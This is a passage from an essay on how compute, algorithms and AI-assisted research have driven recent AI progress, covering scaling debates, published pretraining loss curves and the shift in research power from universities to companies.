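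Outsiders can't check the claim in any detail. The evaluation group METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The redactions are at least consistent with Anthropic's advantage lying in its methods. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought that gains in compute efficiency were a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research.

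Kaplan added that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He said laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

### How compute buys algorithms

Kaplan's two statements are compatible because the usual way of dividing progress between compute and algorithms counts only the compute used to train the model itself. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on computer time to test ideas, and the best ones make its next model three times as efficient. The whole gain counts as algorithmic progress, though the laboratory couldn't have found it without that computer time.

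Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means the work of both people and AI systems, who think of ideas and write the code. Computers run the tests, so labour and compute are each of limited use without the other. If labour stays the same, doubling the research compute speeds up progress by 37 percent. Tadepalli applied this to METR's finding that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. He calculated that AI's share would fall below half if the company had expanded its research compute to keep up with its faster researchers. However, he inferred this expansion from Anthropic's incentives and did not have figures for it.

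The formula can also divide the credit for algorithms between research compute and labour. In the first illustration, physical compute accounts for 56 percent of the growth and algorithms for 44. If research compute also grows fourfold a year, labour grows by half, and algorithmic efficiency rises in step with the two combined, then research compute supplies about 74 percent of the growth in research effort. If it gets the same share of the credit for algorithms, compute is directly or indirectly responsible for 88 percent of the total.

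This figure is only as good as the exponents, which nobody has measured well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, simply assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which would change the answer only slightly. The effect of a large expansion of labour would be greater. Cotra estimates that AI may already be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and in a year of such growth labour would supply most of the increase in research effort. (AI labour runs on computers too, so one could argue about where to count it.)

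Finding a good algorithm doesn't always take a lot of compute. The Transformer produced the largest gain in Gundlach's table, yet its inventors trained even their best model on a single machine. They presumably ran many other experiments first, but the total compute must have been tiny by the standards of 2026. Most of the Transformer's benefit appeared only when other people used far more compute on it.

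Researchers may still need scale to recognise a good invention, because a method that does worse than its rivals with little compute can overtake them with more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. In that case, a laboratory whose compute stopped growing would soon stop benefiting from new ideas.

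### Why the answer depends on how one measures

When the benefit of a method depends on scale, part of the gain comes from compute and algorithms jointly. Davidson illustrates this with an invented example of a company's recipes from 2025 and 2026. The table gives the compute that the 2025 recipe would need to match each model.

| | Trained with 10^25 operations | Trained with 3 × 10^25 operations |
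|---|---|---|
| 2025 recipe | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 recipe | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 |

The company moves from the top left to the bottom right, a tenfold increase in effective compute. Algorithms get 52 percent of the credit if it compares the recipes at the 2026 budget, where the new one is 3.3 times as efficient, but 40 percent if it uses the 2025 budget, where the new one is 2.5 times as efficient. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a gain of about a third appears only when the company changes both the recipe and the budget, and there is no obvious reason to credit that gain to one or the other.

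This shared part can grow larger over longer periods. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who measured the gain years after the invention would credit algorithms with all of the fourfold improvement, although most of it appeared as compute budgets grew. Davidson guesses that companies compare their recipes every few months, when budgets have changed little, so this effect should distort their internal figures much less than it distorts studies that compare 2012 with 2023.

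The right comparison depends on the question. A laboratory deciding whether its new recipe was worth developing should use the budget it will train with. A government asking what would happen if training runs stopped growing should use the old budget, because there would be no extra gain from scale.

### What the laboratories could publish

The most useful data would be a real version of Davidson's table. A company would train its recipe from each year at several compute budgets, including old recipes at new budgets and new recipes at old ones. It would give all the models the same tests and report results before and after post-training. It would also train each recipe on both the old and the new text, because better data may account for a large part of what is now counted as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite one collection of web text whose makers reported a tenfold gain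 in efficiency, though most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. The company wouldn't have to publish the recipes, only how much compute each one needed.

To find out how much compute contributes to research progress, outsiders would also need to know how much each company uses for experiments, including failed ones, and how much for final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate their compute. Totals alone would not isolate the effect of compute, because staff, AI assistance and compute have all grown at the same time. To measure that effect, a company could give some randomly chosen research teams twice their usual compute for a few months and count how many of their improvements still worked in the next large model.

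## Whether scaling known methods is enough or new ones are needed

Compute and algorithms both contributed to the past decade's progress, but a laboratory choosing its next project also needs to know how much more progress the current method can bring. That method is to pretrain a Transformer on text and then train it further with reinforcement learning. By the end of 2025, several people who had helped develop it were saying that it lacked something, while their former colleagues were planning larger training runs.

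### The case that something is missing

Sutskever, who had asked Musk for thousands of GPUs in 2017, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was beginning, for which he still wanted big computers. Companies had liked scaling because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, so the investment was low-risk. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who does well after 100 hours to have a better career. He expected the current approach to keep improving but still fall short, and guessed that a system able to learn as well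 as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Sutton had made a different complaint to Patel two months earlier. Language models learn to predict what a person would say next, but Sutton wants a system that predicts the results of its own actions and learns when its predictions are wrong. He argued that predicting text gives a model no goal, and that without a goal, no output is better than another. Because language models get so much of their knowledge from people, he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as chess programs that learned through self-play overtook those built on human chess knowledge.

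LeCun objects to predicting words at all. He has often argued that if each token has a probability e of making an answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 1 percent and n = 1,000, that probability is about 0.004 percent. This argument looks weaker now because reasoning models write many thousands of tokens and notice and correct some of their mistakes, so an early error need not ruin the answer. His argument about data is better. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. By that age, the child has learned how objects move.

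LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Predicting every pixel wastes computation on details such as leaves in the wind, so his design turns a video into a compact list of numbers, hides part of the video, and trains the network to predict the numbers for the hidden part. A robot can then use the model to predict the results of possible actions before it moves. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) this way on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot footage, it could control a robot to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, though not every time. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

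Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery in 2020, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She cites small models that beat much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, but by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it used only about five times as much training compute, because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion. That is still a real gain for Llama, but some of it came from scaling up the data.

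Jerry Tworek led much of the work on OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found Core Automation. In an interview reported by 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he said a new company can't win by training Transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers the Transformer the bottleneck. He thinks nobody has replaced it because the code for testing an alternative used to be hard to write, and a promising small result then needed a large team and a lot of compute. Coding agents have made the code easier to write, and his company is using them to revisit architectures that others abandoned. He wants a model that keeps learning while people use it.

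### The case for the present recipe

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in a modern AI system are less varied than they look, and mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was showing the same kind of steady gains with scale as pretraining had, so he saw no reason to give up his 2017 hypothesis.

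Other researchers expect fast progress but are unsure what it will lead to. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that AI will automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models very different in kind. He also says Sutskever was in some ways early, because coding agents are now making good ideas more valuable than good execution.

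Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle could keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra said models might excel at anything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise well beyond it, though he thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said the answer depends on how far the Transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip, a distance nobody has measured.

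### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured the losses before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on common limits based on such figures, but the figures are also relevant to whether further pretraining can still improve models.

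For almost three years the loss barely fell. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, predicted the code hardly better than GPT-4 had. The loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the ratio between four and ten.

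The table lists some of these losses next to those Anthropic published on 4 December, along with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures are from 机器之心. The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't comparable.

| Model | Laboratory | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
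| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | OpenAI | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

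A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.47, and 0.761 to 2.14. The change looks small because most of the next token in a program is easy to guess. The formula in the GPT-3 paper implies that going from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2's with an unchanged recipe would have taken about 19 times the compute. This estimate is rough because OpenAI fitted the formula to web text and the formula leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove.

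The drop began about three months after Sutskever spoke, which counts against the idea that pretraining was finished, as some might have taken him to mean. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also interprets the curve as evidence against that idea. But Sutskever's claim was about scaling an existing recipe, and OpenAI's chart shows dates without compute figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the drop came from a bigger run or a better method. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of the dates.

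### Why the loss fell

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 followed about five or six months later, long enough for another large run or two on computers that OpenAI had not yet fully used.

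GPT-4.5 is good evidence for this. It was OpenAI's one clearly larger pretraining run in the flat period, and it had a lower loss than the models before and after it, so scaling worked when OpenAI tried it. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. On average the loss fell by about 0.06 a year between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2, and a backlog would make such a decline look like a long flat period followed by a sudden drop.

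New algorithms probably played a part too, though how large a part is unknown. The two years of research in gw's account would have produced some new methods, and Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent gains at Anthropic makes it likely that they also mattered at OpenAI.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year in which the use of coding agents took off inside OpenAI. That timing fits the later models better than the first ones. If a large run takes three or four months, as outsiders usually estimate, Spud's training must have started by the end of 2025, before most of that increase. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

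Finally, the bend could come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Adding more code to the training text would also lower a model's loss on code without improving it as much at anything else. It is also unclear how OpenAI handled the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to guess, and an uncorrected comparison would hide some of the progress made around 2024. That would make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it can't explain the drop two years later.

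Anthropic's curve helps to choose among these explanations. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 6 percent a year, while OpenAI's was falling by between 2 and 3 percent a year. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for the unreleased model of November, or about 17 percent a year. That is two to three times its earlier rate, while OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast. If AI assistance or some widely known new method were the whole cause of OpenAI's sudden acceleration, Anthropic's would probably be as sharp. A backlog at OpenAI would explain the difference.

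The capability scores are harder to reconcile with the loss, because METR found no bend in them in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons better at length can score higher on benchmarks while its pretraining loss stays the same. OpenAI may have relied more on one of these two kinds of improvement, lower loss or better use of tokens, before 2026 and more on the other afterwards.

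### Reasoning models as a new method

The top rows of the table show that reinforcement learning kept progress going through the flat years. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15 points higher on the index, mainly because of the reinforcement learning that made it a reasoning model.

In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks them. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, with a weight of 0.25. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to reason in ways that lead to right answers, such as checking a result. DeepSeek reported in January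 2025 that this kind of training alone had raised a pretrained model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

According to Tworek, Sutskever told an OpenAI staff meeting in early 2019 that the way to AGI was to train a huge generative model on all the data they could get and then apply reinforcement learning. Tworek wanted to try this as soon as GPT-3 began training, but for a long time the data, algorithms and experiments weren't good enough, and the gains were small. When a run showed some promise, Pachocki gave the team GPUs and told them to see whether it would scale. They increased the amount of reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude, which led to o1 and o3.

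The method was new in the sense that matters for a research budget, because researchers had to spend years finding a version that worked, and a laboratory that had only enlarged GPT-4 would not have found it. That counts against the strong scaling hypothesis as Branwen stated it, with one architecture and ever larger training runs. Once the method worked, however, it could be scaled too. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, and the index rose by another 6.5 points at almost the same loss. This is consistent with Amodei's list, which requires only an objective that can scale.

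Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic had one of about the same size in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from reasoning training, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If so, each laboratory sped up once, when it got reasoning training to work.

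The gains have been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The fourth stayed on its old trend. It was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on conditions like these, which may explain the result. This roughly fits Sutskever's analogy of the student with 10,000 hours of practice, though it is only one test.

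Scaling reinforcement learning also becomes expensive. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line for training compute was only about half as steep as the line for compute used while answering. If a hundredfold increase in answering compute takes a model from 20 to 80 percent on a test, the same gain from training alone would take a ten-thousandfold increase. Companies could afford to scale up this training only because they had started with so little compute for it.

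### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each new generation of GPT used around 100 times as much training compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

Until late 2024, a typical language model used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, the final run costs $20 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, instead of $200 million and $2 million, or about a ninth as much in total. OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments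 and more training problems than it had, and it was under pressure from competitors. It therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

This result counts against the view that enlarging the pretrained model is enough. GPT-4.5 scaled the older method further and its loss fell, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index despite having a worse loss. The result also supports Hooker's claim that compute is a poor guide to performance, at least when the method changes.

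It is weaker evidence that scaling in general had stopped working. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, once experiments are counted, and puts the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The gains from adding small amounts of compute to reasoning training were also bound to run out. That compute could grow about tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 percent of the pretraining budget to all of it in eight months. After that, tripling it takes about as much additional compute as tripling everything else. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the figure. The much lower loss of GPT-6.2 would be expected if the prediction was right, but a large improvement in the pretraining recipe would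 also produce it.

### What each side should expect to see

If the present recipe is enough, the leading models of 2028 should still be Transformers pretrained mostly on text, and larger runs should make them better at tasks nobody trained them for. Raschka's missing chart would be an early test. If the 2026 models lie on the same line as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 when loss is plotted against training compute, plain scaling explains the drop in loss, but if they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods. If gw is right about the backlog, loss should fall more slowly during 2027, perhaps slowing towards the earlier average of 0.06 a year.

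Sutskever's view implies that even after a training run a hundred times larger with the same methods, models would still need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar job. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the ARC-AGI-3 games is some evidence against him, though small games with fixed rules are an easy case. If he is right, fixing the problem would require a change in how models learn, which might well appear first in small models.

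For Sutton, the question would be settled if an agent that learned from its own experience, without human text, overtook language models at something they do well. Reasoning models partly fit this description, because they are trained with rewards and a checker that identifies wrong answers. But they start from human writing, and their parameters normally stay fixed while people use them. LeCun's prediction is easier to test. Given the same robot footage, a world model trained on video should control a robot better than a language model with vision, and the gap should widen in places neither has seen.

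If Hooker is right, the abilities of the largest models should keep appearing within a year or so in models that cost far less to train. It would count against her view if the best models were consistently those that used the most compute. To support his view, Tworek needs an architecture whose loss falls faster than the Transformer's over at least a hundredfold range of compute, with both properly tuned. The Evolved Transformer's early lead shows why a better result at one small size wouldn't be enough.

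## How the results changed the way the field works

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers and companies changed what they count as a contribution, what they publish and whom they reward. Some of these changes had begun years before GPT-3, and others came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though people often credit GPT-3 with all of them.

### What counts as a contribution

The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, mainly enlarged an existing method, which would once have earned little credit. Its four reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, disagreed about how much that mattered. One called it one of the most interesting papers of the deep learning era and recommended it for the best paper award. Another found the gains unsurprising, since the model had more data, parameters and computing power, and complained of "a lack of scientific contributions". A third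 noted that only a few large companies could repeat the work.

The conference accepted the paper by Brown and colleagues. In its official summary of the decision, it described the scientific insights as limited and the contribution as "largely engineering", but judged the experimental findings strong enough to publish.

That December the paper won one of three best paper awards. According to NeurIPS (2020), the committee shortlisted nine of the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, then ranked those nine. Its criteria included whether a paper was creative, likely to last, and "scientific and reproducible". The committee called GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples very surprising. Its choice gave a top prize to a result that came mostly from size and that most of the audience could not check. The committee still valued theoretical work, and the other two winners were theoretical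 papers about strategies in games and approximating large matrices.

Researchers came to value scaling curves as well as large models. The enthusiastic reviewer praised the team for training a series of smaller models to show how performance changed with size. Baidu's researchers had published such curves in 2017, but they became a common kind of evidence after OpenAI's 2020 papers. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details that other researchers would need to repeat the fit. A scaling curve can mislead, much as a table with a badly tuned baseline can, because choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can change the conclusion, as they did when Kaplan and Hoffmann gave different advice about model size.

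Papers also continued to include tables comparing results. One researcher interviewed in 2022 or 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* said the immediate goal of a typical paper was still "to get another 2%" and the bold entry in the table, which marks the best result.

### One model for many tasks

Pretraining language models was one specialty among many in language research before 2019, when it became the starting point for most of the others. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, dates this change to BERT, the model Google released in October 2018. By 2021, nearly all the leading language systems were adaptations of a few pretrained models, such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The report introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is unfinished but serves as the base for many others. It also warned that every system built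 on such a model inherits its flaws.

Conference papers followed the same pattern. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying or using BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers.

GPT-3 let users prompt one model to do many tasks instead of fine-tuning a separate copy for each, though in 2020 fine-tuned models still scored higher on the usual tests. By the time of the interviews, several researchers described prompting as the field's new method, but many of them looked down on the many projects they called "ChatGPT for X".

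The researchers had seen similar surges of papers before. They described a cycle in which a successful new method sets off a rush to apply it to every available task. When the easy results run out, researchers turn to its faults, and eventually somebody finds another method. One researcher compared the papers that followed BERT with those that followed AlexNet, when every other vision paper seemed to fine-tune an ImageNet network on a new dataset. Several thought the latest cycle had narrowed the field more than earlier ones. "Everybody collapses on this one approach," one said, and "everything else gets abandoned." Some blamed reviewers, who have a stake in the current methods. Shared software also makes popular methods much easier to use than unpopular ones.

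By 2021 the narrowing toward Transformers had spread beyond language. The Stanford report lists Transformers for images, speech, tabular data, proteins, molecules and reinforcement learning. Much of this work came too soon after GPT-3 to have been caused mainly by GPT-3.

### How rival laboratories responded

In 2020 Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that, even after GPT-3, it was "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an arms race. He thought that Google Brain was too focused on products, and that DeepMind, Google's other large AI laboratory, had long-term funding and its own plan, so it had no need to bet everything on one idea. Three months after GPT-3, he asked whether anyone could name a new model even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, excluding models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

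DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not announce it until a year later. The table shows some of the models that followed GPT-3, with compute estimated in the same way as GPT-3's.

| Model | Laboratory | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 1 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 1.0 |
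| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 8.0 |

Branwen's forecast of what laboratories would do proved wrong within two years. In October 2025 he added a note to the essay agreeing that GPT-3 had "roughly" started the race he had doubted. His forecast of what they would believe was more accurate. DeepMind's leaders kept saying that general intelligence would need new ideas as well as scale, and a laboratory can train a very large language model without believing that such models are enough.

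Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors were among the founders: Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark. Amodei has since said that the group already shared a strong belief that more compute would keep improving the models, and also believed that scaling had to come with work on safety. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor whose leaders had helped discover the scaling laws.

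In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, and the combined laboratory built the Gemini models. Commercial competition explains the merger better than the 2020 GPT-3 paper does. Google had owned both groups since 2014 and kept them separate for almost three years after GPT-3. It merged them five months after ChatGPT appeared, when Microsoft was already adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine.

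### Who can take part

An industry researcher interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) thought that companies' interest in machine learning had so far changed the direction of very few university projects.

Publication records suggest that the balance was already shifting. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off after AlexNet. They combined records from conferences in other areas of computer science, such as software engineering, into an artificial comparison group that closely tracked the AI conferences before 2012. The table gives the difference between the actual number of papers and the estimate.

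| Institutions | Difference per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 papers |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 papers |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 papers |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 papers |

These figures show a divide between rich and poor institutions more than one between companies and universities, since the top universities gained nearly as much as the firms, which mostly chose them as partners. The divergence was under way before GPT-3. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of it to computing power, because the large firms' papers concentrated on deep learning. The firms also had private data and could pay higher salaries. Between 2004 and 2018, large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities.

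The universities' position looks much worse among the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers had led since 2017, and by 2022 they accounted for 81 percent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

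The gap in ordinary research was smaller. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with a member from industry reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Only around 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

By a rough calculation, a university grant for cloud computing buys a much smaller share of a leading training run than it did in 2020, even though it buys about five times as much compute. In 2020, $50,000 would have bought about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, by Branwen's estimate of the cost. At the price Magic paid for its cheaper run in 2026, it buys about a twentieth. But the limit Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is about 320 times GPT-3's compute, so the same $50,000 buys as little as one part in 6,000 of a leading run.

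Both groups of researchers wanted governments to help. Ahmed and Wahed supported a national research cloud, and the United States and Britain have since set up public computing programmes for AI research. Besiroglu and colleagues would reserve public computing mainly for work that companies neglect, such as outside scrutiny of large models, safety research, and models for neglected diseases or rarely supported languages. That would be useful, but companies would still decide how to build the leading models.

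### How academics responded

GPT-3 worried some academics, but ChatGPT caused something closer to panic. Saphra, Cho and colleagues wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) that many language researchers were having an existential crisis over ChatGPT and wondering what was left for them to do. Togelius and Yannakakis offered "survival strategies for depressed AI academics" in *Choose Your Weapon* (2023). Both were professors with secure jobs who worked on AI for games, and they wrote mainly for younger colleagues.

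They wrote that when OpenAI or DeepMind takes up a university group's topic, the group is like a small-town shop when Walmart opens next door, and can hardly compete directly. One recent program that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft had trained for nine days on 720 GPUs, which would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. That figure covers only the successful run, and a laboratory also needs enough compute for months of failed attempts.

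Many of their suggestions amount to choosing problems on which scale matters less:

- Test an idea on a toy problem, and leave it to others to try it at full size. This works less well for language, which is hard to shrink.
- Study or adapt the models that companies release. Researchers still understand them poorly, and somebody has to look for ways to break them.
- Build small models for phones, cars and other devices with little memory.
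- Work with experts in other subjects, or on problems that almost nobody yet considers important. Togelius and Yannakakis had done this themselves with programs that generate game levels.
- Try methods that theory says should fail. Companies lose money on failures, while a failed university experiment can still be instructive, and neural networks themselves survived because a few people kept working on them against the prevailing view.

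They also listed giving up, by which they meant settling for small questions and minor journals.

Each of these choices has a drawback. A group that relies on a released model can't study how different pretraining would have changed it, and a specialist topic may never attract interest at the main conferences. The advice to try unlikely methods is the most relevant to the argument over scaling, because following it would preserve algorithm-first research in universities while companies concentrate on what already works.

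Saphra and colleagues were more hopeful, because the field had been through something similar. In 2005 Franz Och of Google gave a talk on machine translation whose main slide showed quality rising each time his team doubled its training text, up to more than a trillion words. Google had used over a thousand processor cores. Professors worried about their grant applications, and doctoral students about their unfinished dissertations. Large commercial systems led in translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware convincingly beat them in 2013, helped by KenLM, an efficient free program. Soon afterwards neural networks replaced the whole approach. Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Saphra, had helped to invent attention during that change.

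They concluded from this history that gaps in scale are temporary. They noted that BERT, once out of reach for many small laboratories, now ran on an ordinary laptop. They recommended work on better measures of quality, on languages and subjects with little data, and on methods that might suit future hardware.

The comparison is encouraging but has weaknesses. Universities caught up by 2013 because Google's gains had slowed and ordinary computers kept improving. Since 2020, companies have increased their spending much faster than chips have become cheaper, and after six years the gap in compute is wider. Saphra and colleagues also wrote that gains in algorithmic efficiency usually hold at every scale, but later tests of optimizers and Transformer designs only partly support this. In their own history, researchers in the 2000s often found that grammar helped translation systems trained on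 little text, but none of the promising ideas lasted when Google tested them at full size.

### What the laboratories publish

OpenAI's publications became less open gradually and unevenly. It kept GPT-3's parameters private after releasing GPT-2's, but it published GPT-3's total compute, which it had not done for GPT-2. A NeurIPS reviewer thought the GPT-3 paper gave enough detail for anyone who could afford it to reproduce the results.

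The sharper break came with GPT-4 in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Even the chart showing that OpenAI had accurately forecast the model's loss gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Togelius and Yannakakis called the model "shockingly capable and shockingly closed-sourced". Google had published the number of parameters, the amount of text and the number of chips for PaLM in April 2022, but it didn't give the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023.

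According to Besiroglu and colleagues, publishing helps companies attract staff and investors, advertises their skill and stops competitors from patenting an idea, while secrecy keeps rivals from copying it. Before ChatGPT, language models earned little money, and laboratories gained mostly reputation from them. Once the models became valuable products, laboratories had more reason to keep their work secret. Two competitors stopped giving basic figures within three months of each other, which fits this explanation better than a gradual growth of concern about safety.

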